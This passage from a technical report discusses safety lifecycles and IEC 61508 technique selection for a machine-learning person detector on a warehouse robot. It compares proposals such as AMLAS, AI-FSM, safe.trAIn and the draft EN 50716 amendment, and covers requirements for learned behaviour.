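Machine learning appears in the row for software design and development, where ISO/IEC place knowledge acquisition and AI data engineering. Knowledge acquisition means gathering what people know about the task, such as how warehouse staff move between racks. AI data engineering covers collecting, cleaning and labelling the images. In the same phase, a conventional team designs modules and writes code.

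With this placement, the software safety requirements come first, so a team should set a miss rate before seeing what its existing photographs allow. The data set becomes the output of a development phase, and IEC 61508 requires every such output to be verified. Someone therefore has to check the images against a written specification, as a reviewer would check a module design. Retraining after delivery counts as modification and needs an impact analysis.

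Machine-learning teams rarely get the data right the first time. Both standards let a team repeat phases or change their order, as long as it deals with the effects on the other phases. For example, a team can collect more night-time images late in a project, but it has to work out which tests and documents the new images affect.

Matching processes by name gives each activity a place in the plan, but completing a process from ISO/IEC 5338 does not guarantee that a team has produced what IEC 61508 requires. According to a note in the annex, IEC 61508 defines mandatory inputs, activities and outputs, whereas ISO/IEC 5338 defines processes. A team could therefore do its data engineering exactly as ISO/IEC 5338 describes and still have no module design specification. Verification also matches only loosely. In IEC 61508 it follows every phase, but the annex lists the ISO/IEC 5338 verification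 process only once, beside the software validation plan.

The placement also hides a disagreement about whether the labelled images are part of the specification or the implementation. The detector has no written rule for recognising people, so the labels partly serve as its specification. If annotators leave out hands that stick out from behind shelves, the network will learn to ignore them, and a test against the same labels will not reveal the error. A team that treats data engineering purely as implementation would test the network against the labels but might never check whether the labels cover the hazard.

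### Extending the V-model

Aviation engineers have redrawn the V as a W. The process that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes came out of a study of neural networks in safety-critical applications. It starts from the requirements and design of the system or subsystem and continues as follows:

1. Manage the requirements allocated to the learned component.
2. Manage the data.
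3. Manage the learning process.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the learning process.
6. Implement the model on its target.
7. Verify and integrate the inference model, which is the version that runs in the product.
8. Verify the data and the learning independently.
9. Verify the requirements of the learned component.

The middle peak of the W is the verification of the learning process, which happens before the network is converted. The team has to verify both the original network and the converted one, so it does not need to choose which counts as the finished module. It needs to test the converted network to notice detections lost to the compiler's rounding, and the original to tell whether a miss came from training or from conversion.

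The W-shaped lifecycle replaces the bottom of the V-model, where a programmer would design and code the module. EASA developed it alongside aviation guidance on systems and software, so a machine builder has to work out which document in IEC 61508 or ISO 13849 corresponds to each step.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, make a different change. They argue that a developer has to go through the V repeatedly, because experience in the field keeps revealing situations that the data did not cover. They based their model on a comparison of three processes from automated driving:

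- *VVM*, a German research project, keeps a single V but builds it around scenarios. Engineers describe the operating conditions, specify the expected behaviour, identify hazards, decide how to treat the risks, implement the system and then test it in scenarios drawn from the same description.
- *Waymo* predicts safety from simulation and test drives before deployment and compares the predictions with performance on the road afterwards. Ullrich and colleagues describe each round as two Vs in succession, one for the process and one for the product.
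- *Tesla* trains a network on an initial data set and runs it silently in customers' cars. More than 200 triggers pick out likely errors. Tesla then labels the new data, retrains and tests the network, and sends it out again.

Ullrich and colleagues call the result the iterative data-based V-model. It covers development, verification, validation and the continuous integration of new versions, and it gives both real and synthetic data a formal place in these activities. The model is deliberately general. They say it is not a complete safety process leading to approval, and they leave the safety argument and the assessment to its users. They also sketch how it would apply to automated driving, but this does not test the model in practice.

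Repeated passes take a lot of work under IEC 61508, because each new set of weights in a safety function is a modification. A car maker may want to retrain every few weeks, but the robot's builder would have to repeat the impact analysis, the verification and probably part of the assessment each time. Silent operation is easier to adopt. If a laser scanner performs the protective stop, the builder can run the camera network beside it with no connection to the brakes and record every case in which their outputs differ. Moving from silent operation to a safety function still requires a safety argument, and Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla has published nothing about how it takes that step.

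### AI-FSM, an annex to functional safety management

A company that already builds safety controllers has a functional safety management (FSM) system, which governs how it plans projects, assigns roles, controls documents and carries out reviews. It will not want to replace that system for one neural network. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to be used with conventional FSM. The company keeps its usual plans, specifications and verification reports, and follows extra steps where AI enters the V-model.

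Researchers at the technology centre Ikerlan explain in HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems* that the annex is needed because AI development "crashes head-on" with conventional safety management. The conventional process moves from safety goals to requirements and then to system, software and hardware design, so that the result is safe by construction.

SAFEXPLAIN was a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025. Its page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, is titled *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* and describes a lifecycle that covers preparing training and validation data, training the network, and running the trained network in operation (inference). Data preparation and training belong at the bottom of the V-model. Inference starts there and continues into the operation phase, because the network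 has to run on a particular processor and receives images that nobody has labelled.

The project also designed architectures for three roles of machine learning: supplying extra safety-related information, intervening in how the system manages safety, and carrying out the safety function itself. The robot's detector has the third role, the most demanding.

SAFEXPLAIN tested its methods in three case studies from the automotive, railway and space industries. The railway case is the most similar to the robot. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes its vision system, which detects people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors and estimates where they are. In the space case, a spacecraft approaches a satellite and estimates the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale images. AIKO, which led this case, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* a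 live demonstration with sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances of the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly the team injected.

That result is better evidence for the architecture than for the lifecycle. The team knew which anomalies it would inject, and a demonstration does not show whether following AI-FSM would have prevented a gap in the training data. A trial of the lifecycle would have to examine whether the documents it produces are complete and whether the checks find mistakes.

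*Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) comes closer to such a trial. ASPICE is a model that the car industry uses to assess development processes, and its current version includes processes for machine-learning engineering (MLE). The paper compares these processes with AI-FSM as the project applied it in the railway demonstration. The two lifecycles proved strongly compatible, with some limitations. But a high-level match was not enough, and the comparison would have to cover individual practices and the content of each document. The same must apply to Annex D of TR 5469, which matches only names.

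CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively by March 2024, but it does not identify the assessors or the scope of the assessment. The functional safety company exida was a partner in the project, so its participation is not an independent assessment. A builder can therefore use AI-FSM as a guide but cannot cite the CORDIS statement as a certification body's approval.

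The car industry offers a clearer example of what such an approval covers. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification to ISO/PAS 8800, which adds AI requirements to the existing automotive safety standards. The certificate covers the management processes of a research and development centre of the Chinese car maker Dongfeng, not any network developed there. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to combine it with older standards. A white paper by Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, merges it with the standards for functional safety and for intended functionality into a single lifecycle, using an AI-based motor controller as its example.

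### AMLAS and the case for the detector

A complete set of phase documents records what the team did but may not explain why the detector is safe enough. The team has to explain this itself because the experience behind the prescribed techniques does not extend to fitted weights.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building up those reasons during development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. AMLAS focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, which is how the robot's builder trains the detector.

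| Stage | Work on the person detector | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the detector, the robot and the warehouse, and decide which safety requirements apply to the detector | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; allocated safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Translate those requirements into measurable performance and robustness, and validate the translation | ML safety requirements; validation results |
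| 3. Data | Specify, produce and check the images | Data requirements with a justification report; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one | The trained model |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on images that were not in the training data | Evidence that the model meets its requirements |
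| 6. Deployment | Integrate the network and check that the robot still meets its safety requirements | Evidence from the integrated system |

Each stage also produces part of an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for its stated use. The York team draws the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. Claims at the top are divided into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also records the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

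For each stage, AMLAS supplies a template that Paterson and colleagues call an argument pattern. The developer fills in the blanks with project details. For the robot, the top claim would be "The person detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the warehouse." The documents from the scoping stage provide the context. The template includes the explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements, because AMLAS does not repeat the hazard analysis.

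The argument then splits into development and deployment. On the development side the team has to support two claims:

- The measurable requirements are a valid translation of the original safety requirements.
- The model satisfies the measurable requirements, both in normal conditions and when light, visibility and other conditions vary.

The claim about translation has no close counterpart in the conventional V-model, and the York team's example shows why it matters. In the example, a self-driving car has to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, produce false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. The team turns these requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score combines missed signs, false detections and the placement of the boxes, so good results on two of them can make up for poor results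 on the third. The pattern has a place for a proof that the translation is sound, but the developer has to supply it by showing that every network that meets the target also meets the three original requirements.

In the V-model, AMLAS scoping belongs at the software safety requirements specification because it takes its input from the system safety requirements. The next three AMLAS stages replace module design and coding, verification corresponds to module testing, and deployment corresponds to integration and validation. The stages run in parallel with development, and a result in one can require the team to revisit another. For example, if the detector fails in fog from a cold store, the team may need a new robustness requirement and more images.

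Scoping also makes the team examine components it would otherwise leave out. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that safety analysis of driving automation has traditionally excluded components subject only to ordinary quality management, even though AI components in that group can contribute to hazards. The robot's learned route planner, at usage level C, is one such component.

Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects and has supported guidance in defence, healthcare and the automotive industry. This is wider documented use than any of the other proposals has. However, these reports come from the method's developers, and use in a project does not mean that a certification body has accepted the method.

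An assurance case also does not match Route 1S of IEC 61508, which depends on compliance with set requirements rather than on how convincing an argument and its evidence are. A team developing a learned component needs both, because a persuasive case for the detector would not excuse a lack of configuration management, and a project that had met every requirement in the tables might still be unable to explain why the detector sees people in dark overalls.

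For machinery, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the sensor maker ifm electronic, take a similar view in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*. They consider ticking off long lists of requirements insufficient, and propose a lifecycle in which design, verification and validation, and operation all contribute to an assurance case. After deployment, *safety performance indicators* show whether the claims in that case still hold. For a person detector, the indicator could be the number of successive frames in which it misses someone, with an alarm after five.

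That indicator is harder to implement than it sounds, because a detector that misses a person cannot report the miss. The robot would need another sensor for comparison, or somebody would have to review recordings later. Locherer and colleagues also observe that notified bodies, the organisations that EU member states authorise to assess products before sale, have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic method for assessing such products. A builder should therefore discuss the chosen lifecycle with the assessor before starting work on the data.

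### What railways have tried

Railway engineers face the same problem. Their software standard, EN 50716, has graded tables of techniques like those of IEC 61508-3, and its Table A.3 includes a row on artificial intelligence and machine learning. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on the subject for comment until 26 June. iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page that reproduces text from the draft, gives April 2027 as the planned publication date.

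The draft amendment adds explanations but no new technical requirements. The committee considers standards for AI in railways too immature to justify relaxing the existing provisions. The draft amendment divides machine learning into three steps: building the training data, building a model with undetermined parameters, and designing an algorithm that adjusts them. It treats work on the model and the algorithm as conventional software engineering. If the function has a SIL, the team has to develop the software for both according to the standard.

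That reading is stricter than it first appears. The training algorithm runs only on the developer's computers, so IEC 61508 would treat it as a support tool. If the robot's builder trained the detector with an open-source framework, the builder would struggle to show that the framework had been developed to a safety standard.

The draft calls four problems "hard", because nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, will solve them:

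- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- validating that the algorithm has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with the lack of causality in what the software learns

The railway committee does not use the classes of TR 5469, but its description comes closer to class III than to class II.

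Under the draft, Table A.3 does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data. A developer could claim that weights are application data, since a program reads them in the same way as it reads a track layout. This would be a weak defence because, according to iTeh's text of the draft, the overall software, including the trained part, has to reach the integrity level of its function.

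The amendment is more directly useful for tools that change over time, such as cloud services. It recommends recording the versions of their models and data, and keeping local copies where possible. The robot's builder should do the same for an online labelling service, because the labels may otherwise be impossible to reproduce two years later.

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, went further and designed a lifecycle for driverless regional trains. Its perception system has to detect people on the track, as well as heavy obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues describe the process in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023). (MLOps is the practice of automating the steps from data to a running model.) They connect three lifecycles, for system engineering, machine learning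 and safety engineering. Both of the others supply input to the safety lifecycle, whose six stages include:

- an analysis of failures and of deficiencies in the intended function
- a concept for arguing that the train is sufficiently safe
- the development of the safety case
- an independent safety assessment

*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk by a Siemens engineer who worked on the project, describes how the automated part works. The pipeline checks for changes, fetches curated data, trains and evaluates the model, verifies it with a separate library and publishes it as a package. A virtual test field then runs the package with the rest of the perception software in simulated scenarios. The team stores the cases that the model handles badly to reuse them later.

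The project's safety case has five pillars: suitable processes, redundancy in the architecture, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. For the pillar on understanding, the team checked which visual concepts a network used to recognise obstacles, and found identical scores for vehicles and people on the rails. Zeller takes this as a sign that the network was responding to something common to both scenes, which a miss rate on a test set would not have shown.

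For the process pillar, the team works through a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, poorly split data and changes in the data over time. It selects the relevant concerns, breaks each one down for the application, writes verifiable requirements, and collects evidence throughout the lifecycle. For the robot, inaccurate labels could become a requirement that a second annotator finds no more than a set number of unlabelled people in a sample of images. The stated goal is to demonstrate the absence of each concern, but in practice the team demonstrates that a measured value is below a threshold, and it has to justify that threshold separately.

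This method transfers to a warehouse more easily than the project's safety target does. safe.trAIn aims to be as safe overall as a human driver, and translates this into a probability of failure on demand of about 1%. It measures this as the share of relevant people and obstacles that the system misses, or one minus recall. A measure per encounter makes sense for regional trains, which seldom meet an obstacle, but the robot meets people all day. If one person an hour stepped into its path and the detector missed 1% of them, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻² per hour, ten thousand times the limit for PL d.

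Zeller also says the five pillars should compensate for each other's weaknesses. IEC 61508 allows less compensation because the weakest result limits the claim. Good monitoring would not make up for a detector that fell short of SC 2 unless the builder claimed the monitor as an independent element.

safe.trAIn has had more contact with assessors than the other research proposals. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the TÜV organisations in the project prepared a conceptual assessment. They were partners in the project, and they assessed a concept rather than a train ready for service. The project also produced two German specifications, one defining terms for AI in railways (DIN DKE SPEC 99002) and one on describing the conditions in which a system may operate (DIN DKE SPEC 99004). Even so, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the standards body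 DIN, write that there are still no established development processes for AI-based perception.

### A combination for the warehouse robot

The proposals overlap, and a small company could easily write the same document three times. The builder can avoid this by keeping its existing V-model as the master plan. Annex D then shows where data collection and training go. The two verification points of the W become two review dates, one before conversion and one after it. AMLAS provides the structure of the assurance case, and its data requirements can also serve as the design document that IEC 61508 calls for from that phase, if the document includes the identifiers and links needed for traceability.

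AI-FSM suits a company with several AI projects better than a company with one, because its benefit comes from sharing one management system across projects. The railway list of concerns works well as a checklist at each review. None of this supplies the acceptance criteria, such as how many images are enough or what miss rate is low enough, so the builder has to justify those separately.

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves to the developer |
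|---|---|---|
| Annex D of TR 5469 | A place for data work among the phases of IEC 61508 | The content of every document, and most of the verification steps |
| W-shaped process | Separate verification of the trained and the converted network | The link to machinery standards, and the pass criteria |
| Iterative data-based V-model | Repeated development with real and synthetic data | The safety argument, and the cost of assessing each new version |
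| AI-FSM | Steps for data, training and inference within an existing management system | Agreement with an assessor, since no named body has published an approval |
| AMLAS | Six stages with documents and templates for the argument | Hazard analysis, safety management, and proof that the measurable requirements are the right ones |
| safe.trAIn | A list of AI-specific concerns, and a pipeline tied to a safety case | A target suited to machinery, and thresholds for each concern |
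| Draft amendment to EN 50716 | A description of the unsolved problems, and advice on tools that change | The lifecycle itself |

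## Selecting techniques from the IEC 61508-3 tables

The safety plan has to name the techniques the team will use in each phase of the lifecycle. IEC 61508-3 lists the candidates in 19 tables with 152 rows. The robot's distance-comparison module is ordinary code, so the team can choose from the rows as written. The detector is a trained network, and many rows refer to things it doesn't have, such as pointers and subroutines.

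Annex A of TR 5469 covers the same 19 tables and comments on how each row applies to AI. It omits the grades for the four SILs, so the team has to read it alongside the standard to see how much a missing technique matters at SIL 2.

### Shared code and the trained model

Many of the comments in ISO/IEC (2024) distinguish elements by whether they depend on the use case. A *use-case-independent* element does the same job in any product. ISO/IEC give the example of a CUDA C++ library, which does a network's arithmetic on a graphics processor, whether in a robot or a medical scanner. A *use-case-dependent* element is specific to one task, and they give the model as an example. On the robot, the weights depend on the use case, but the inference library and the runtime do not.

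The network code, which arranges the layers, is harder to classify. Engineers choose it for this detector, but reviewers can read it like any other program. In their comments on 18 rows, ISO/IEC treat "the code describing the model" much like the library, with the reservation that it is less expressive than traditional code. That reservation is too mild, because the same network code could detect people or forklifts, depending on the training labels. Reviewing it therefore cannot show whether the robot will stop for a person.

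### The verdicts in numbers

The table below counts every numbered or lettered row once. Where one comment covers several rows, each of them gets the same verdict.

| Verdict | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable as for other software | 104 | Functional testing, impact analysis, configuration management |
| Applicable to code, but limited or harder for the model or its data | 41 | Coding standards, language subsets, module size limits |
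| Difficult, or possible only in part | 4 | Certified tools, formal proof |
| Not appropriate | 1 | Stateless software design |
| Under review | 2 | AI fault correction, dynamic reconfiguration |

For 14 of the 41 rows, ISO/IEC call the technique "very difficult" for the model.

The tables repeat techniques, so the 104 applicable rows do not mean that a machine-learning pipeline meets two thirds of the standard. Functional and black-box testing appears under module testing, hardware integration and system validation, and 13 of the 104 rows concern traceability. The count also applies only to the 2010 edition, because the third edition gathers the traceability requirements into one table. IEC (2026) lists changes that include new requirements on regression testing and the transfer of software failure analysis from the assessment phase to architecture design. The transfer could help the robot's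 team, because ISO/IEC advise including data engineering in failure analysis, and at the architecture stage the team can still add a sensor if the analysis finds a gap in the data.

Five tables contain 34 of the 41 split verdicts: programming languages and tools, detailed design, coding standards, static analysis, and the modular approach. These tables deal most directly with how people write and read source code. In nine other tables, including those on system validation, modification and assessment, every row is applicable.

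Most of the split verdicts (27) are in Annex B of the standard, which is informative, while Annex A is normative, meaning part of the requirements (IEC, 2010). Annex B's informative status only partly reduces the importance of these verdicts, because rows in Annex A refer to Annex B for their content. For example, the row on design and coding standards refers to the table that lists the coding rules.

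### Coding rules, state and module size

The nine rows of the coding table call for a coding standard, forbid dynamic objects and automatic type conversion, and limit pointers, recursion and interrupts. ISO/IEC consider all nine applicable to libraries but very difficult to apply to models. The rules exist to prevent common programming mistakes, whereas a set of weights is spoiled by other mistakes, such as missing images or wrong labels. A team that claims the weights comply because they contain no pointers or recursion has therefore not shown that the weights are free of those mistakes. ISO/IEC add that the restrictions on dynamic objects and variables sometimes do not suit object-oriented languages, so even the robot's C++ library may need a justified exception.

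The same conclusion applies to the rows on programming languages. A language subset forbids constructs that programmers often get wrong, so it can't be applied to weights, which contain no such constructs. The nearest equivalent, a short list of permitted layer types, would make the network code and the graph compiler easier to check but the weights no easier to understand. For certified tools, ISO/IEC distinguish TensorFlow, an off-the-shelf product used for training, from TensorRT, which they describe as certified. The TensorRT certificate is useful only for the conversion step.

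Stateless design is the only technique that ISO/IEC reject outright, and they give no reason. Software is stateless if its output depends only on the current input, which makes testing easier because earlier inputs cannot affect the result. The robot's detector is stateless because it processes one image at a time with fixed weights and stores nothing between images. The rejection would make sense for a network that tracks people from one frame to the next. Since the annex is only guidance, the robot's team can disagree with it and claim the technique.

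ISO/IEC suggest basing module size limits on the number of parameters, nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. They also redefine complexity in terms of size and the connections between layers, because deep networks typically have no branching statements. They propose no specific limits. In conventional software, a size limit keeps a module small enough for a reviewer to understand. A cap of ten million parameters would be easy to check but wouldn't serve that purpose, because no reviewer could understand a network of that size.

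The applicability of the modular approach differs across three tables. Under architecture design, it is applicable. Under detailed design, it is limited to software and model architecture, and "rather not applicable" to data. The third table divides the approach into six rules, of which only the fully defined interface is applicable without reservation. The robot's team can meet that rule by specifying the image format and the list of boxes and scores. Dividing the network itself into modules is less useful because training adjusts its layers together, so no layer has its own specification to test it against.

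### What "applicable" means for the weights

According to a note at the start of this annex of TR 5469, it applies to class I elements, and the next annex covers class II. Yet ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to belong to class II or III. An element is in class I if existing standards suffice for it, so it is almost true by definition that existing techniques apply to it. The annex's comments also go well beyond class I, to trained models, changing environments and voting between networks. A developer who reads that a technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well" could easily assume that it applies to a model's weights.

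Some of the 104 rows can be applied to weights. Configuration management is an example, because a set of weights is a file that the team can identify, store and protect from unauthorised changes. Impact analysis works less well. ISO/IEC recommend planning for changes with a model change protocol, which sets out what will happen when, for instance, someone detects an anomaly. But Morikawa and Matsubara found that engineers cannot confine the effects of retraining to one part of a network, so engineers analysing new weights will usually conclude that the change affects everything.

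The team can carry out the techniques in other rows but gains less confidence from them. Equivalence class testing divides the possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, then tests a few inputs from each. For the module that compares distances, one group contains every distance below the limit, and a reviewer can confirm from the code that it treats them all alike. The team can also define groups for the detector, such as crouching people in dim light. But nobody can confirm that the network treats all images in a group alike, so a correct result for one crouching worker is only weak evidence that the network will detect another.

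Graceful degradation has a similar problem. ISO/IEC suggest applying it when the certainty of an output falls, so the robot might slow down when the detector's scores are low. A common estimate of certainty is an input's distance from the boundary between two classes, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) notes that this estimate becomes less reliable for rare inputs. A person in an unusual posture is a rare input, and the network may miss that person without any drop in its estimated certainty.

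ISO/IEC's comment on the first table, which covers the specification of safety requirements, is even weaker support. ISO/IEC points out that nearly every machine-learning paper uses semi-formal methods, in the form of block diagrams and descriptions of layers. These describe a network's architecture, but the table is for methods that specify what the network must detect.

Annex B of ISO/IEC TR 5469 illustrates a different method for class II elements. The team lists the properties the component needs, works out at which stage each one matters, and chooses methods and compliance criteria for it. The warehouse robot example lists six properties: specifiability, domain shift (a difference between the training and working environments), verifiability, robustness, interpretability and transparency. The annex works through only verifiability, at one stage. Its criteria include test plans and a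 stopping rule fixed in advance, but no numerical values. The annex then states that the same analysis covers the other properties and puts the network in class II. The robot's builder cannot rely on that conclusion without doing the remaining analyses.

### Two audits of the car industry's tables

Researchers had asked the same questions about cars several years before TR 5469 appeared. ISO 26262, the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508, has similar tables in its Part 6, graded by four automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in these tables, 34 of them for individual units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture around them.

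They then sorted the 34 techniques into those that a team could use directly, those that needed adapting, and those that did not apply. About 40% did not apply. Most of the directly usable techniques were black-box methods, such as boundary value analysis. Fault injection was also directly usable, because a tester can break a network's links or change its weights at random. Techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends were more often applicable than the rest, but mainly at the lower ASILs.

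Salay and colleagues attributed the gap to the standard's bias towards languages such as C, a bias that also makes it harder to use other mature kinds of programming. They proposed that the standard specify techniques by their intent. For example, a ban on reusing variable names helps people understand the code and notice bugs, so the standard could instead require accepted techniques for increasing clarity.

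The 2018 audit covered 83 methods and calculated what a team loses without a specification or without a model that people can interpret. For each ASIL a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where the sums run over all methods m for verification or for testing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 if it is not. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs.

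| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an implementation that nobody can interpret | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural person detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but lacking both cannot leave more usable methods than lacking one, so the detector scores at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores measure how many methods remain usable, weighted by recommendation, not how well the methods work. They also depend on the researchers' yes-or-no judgement of each method.

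Salay and Czarnecki adapted three requirements of Part 6 and added twelve new ones on topics such as data sets, model choice, training and the analysis of test results. One new requirement is a decision gate at the start of software development, which forbids the use of machine learning for any safety requirement that conventional code can acceptably implement. In their example, a programmer can implement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with suitable sensors, but nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian.

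This gate could rule out the robot's network, because a robot that stops for every obstacle also stops for people. To justify the network, the builder would have to show why stopping for every obstacle isn't acceptable, perhaps because the robot works so close to racks and pallets that it would hardly move.

In their 2018 audit, Salay and Czarnecki found that ISO 26262's ten rules on unit design, such as one entry and one exit per function, were of little use in machine learning, and they called the lack of accepted replacements a gap in safety assurance. In 2024, ISO/IEC reached much the same conclusion about the equivalent rules in IEC 61508-3 and offered no replacements apart from new measures of size and complexity.

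*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on a series of workshops in which Swedish automotive experts confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. The paper also points to a precedent in ISO 26262, which already waived some of its requirements for model-based development, where engineers design software as diagrams and generate the code from them.

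### When a highly recommended technique does not fit

IEC 61508-3 requires a team to select techniques appropriate to the safety integrity level, but its tables only recommend which ones. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended In* (2025), a support page from a maker of automation equipment, explains that a team may choose techniques from outside the tables, which are "not checklists". A team that omits a highly recommended technique should record its reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Even a team that follows every recommendation has to document its choice of techniques.

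The explanation is probably older than the page, since a companion page, Omron's *Does IEC 61508 Require A Quantitative Risk Analysis To Be Carried Out*, credits its text to IEC in 2005, before the current edition. But The 61508 Association's guide to the 2010 edition takes the same approach. Under this guide, developers may use alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard, and the assessor must make sure that they suit the requirement and the SIL.

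Neither source sets out what a justification must contain. The standard's Annex C offers a starting point because it links techniques to the properties they are meant to achieve. A convincing justification for the detector would answer four questions:

- Which part of the component can the technique not be used on, and why?
- Which property was the technique meant to achieve?
- How does the substitute achieve that property, and with what rigour?
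- What does the substitute leave uncovered, and which other measure deals with that?

Under Annex C, SIL 2 needs only R1, the lowest level of rigour. A team would be unwise to rely on R1 when substituting a new technique for a conventional one. The new technique needs better evidence of its own because it lacks the years of industrial experience behind the conventional one.

The following are possible answers to the last three questions for some of the difficult rows. An assessor may reject the suggested substitutes.

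| Technique | Purpose | Possible substitute for the weights | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | Prevent common mistakes | Written rules for images, labels and training scripts | Whether a network trained under the rules detects people reliably |
| Module size limit | Keep modules small enough to review | The smallest network that meets the requirements | The meaning of individual weights |
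| Walk-through | Let a second person find faulty logic | A review of which parts of each image led to the output | Images that nobody reviewed |

The robot's builder needs the last row under either standard, because ISO 13849-1 also calls for a code walk-through at PL d. Reviewers can walk through the library and the network code in the usual way. For the weights, Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could recognise bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising people. The reviewer would first need to see the logic, and for this Salay and Czarnecki suggest programs such as LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output.

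With such a program, the team could examine a sample of test images, including both detections and misses. If the network had detected a worker mainly because of the pallet truck next to them, the team would record a fault even though the test had passed. Salay and Czarnecki warn against explanations from a second model trained to describe how a human might justify the result, because such explanations do not reflect what the network did.

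The substitute is still weaker than the original because each explanation covers a single image, while a walk-through of conventional code covers logic that applies to every input. The justification should include this limitation and another measure for the images without explanations, such as an independent monitor.

If there is any doubt about the choice of techniques, The 61508 Association expects the team to have them assessed early in the project. The assessor checks whether the methods, languages and tools are consistent, complement one another and suit the particular problems of the development. Each type of processor needs its own assessment, so the robot's graphics processor and main processor are assessed separately. The best time to assess the techniques for the detector is before the team collects any images, because an assessor who rejects the substitute for the walk-through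 may also require a different network or a second sensor.

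## Writing requirements for behaviour that is learned from examples

Once the assessor has accepted the techniques, the robot's team must write down what the detector has to do. Every later check refers back to these requirements. Some follow from simple physics, but the rest depend on the word "person", which nobody knows how to define precisely for a camera image.

### Behaviour without a written rule

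If the module that compares distances reacts too late, a reviewer can look up the requirement, find the code that implements it, and see which test should have caught the fault. If the detector misses a crouching worker, the reviewer has no individual statement about crouching workers to trace the behaviour to or verify it against. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) explains that the selection of training data, together with the loss function, takes the place of a formal specification of behaviour. The designers' intentions are then only implicit in the images and labels.

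Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. They cite evidence that rules can only partly define such everyday categories, and that people also need examples. In an earlier audit, Salay and colleagues suggested that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". However, the V-model assumes a complete specification at every level, because without one the safety case cannot connect the finished software to the hazards.

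In Salay and Czarnecki's view, a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. The rule "stop whenever the distance is below 4.8 metres" covers unlisted cases such as 3.17 metres, whereas fifty thousand labelled images give the correct output only for those images. Good results on the same images do not verify the model either, because it was trained to fit them.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the component's specification, though one that will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. For the robot, this would mean that a network that detects a standing worker and a kneeling worker also detects a worker halfway between the two positions. That is plausible, but no document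 states it and the training procedure does not guarantee it.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls it a virtue that neural networks need no explicit specification, because this makes them suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail.

### Fixing one risk can disturb another

In a conventional project, the hazard analysis lists the risks, the team assigns countermeasures to each, and the designers usually keep the countermeasures from interfering with one another so that they can test each one alone. ISO/IEC point out that training data do not allow this separation. If the robot's team adds 5,000 images of crouching workers, it cannot be certain what the network will learn from them, and it cannot test their influence separately. The new images also change weights that the network uses to detect standing workers, so an earlier countermeasure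 may become less effective.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car. They added images of cylinders to the training data so that the car would not brake for simple objects, and they found these images essential. The trained network still mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians in more than 400 test images. The cylinder images had reduced the risk of braking for simple objects, but nobody could have predicted from the data by how much.

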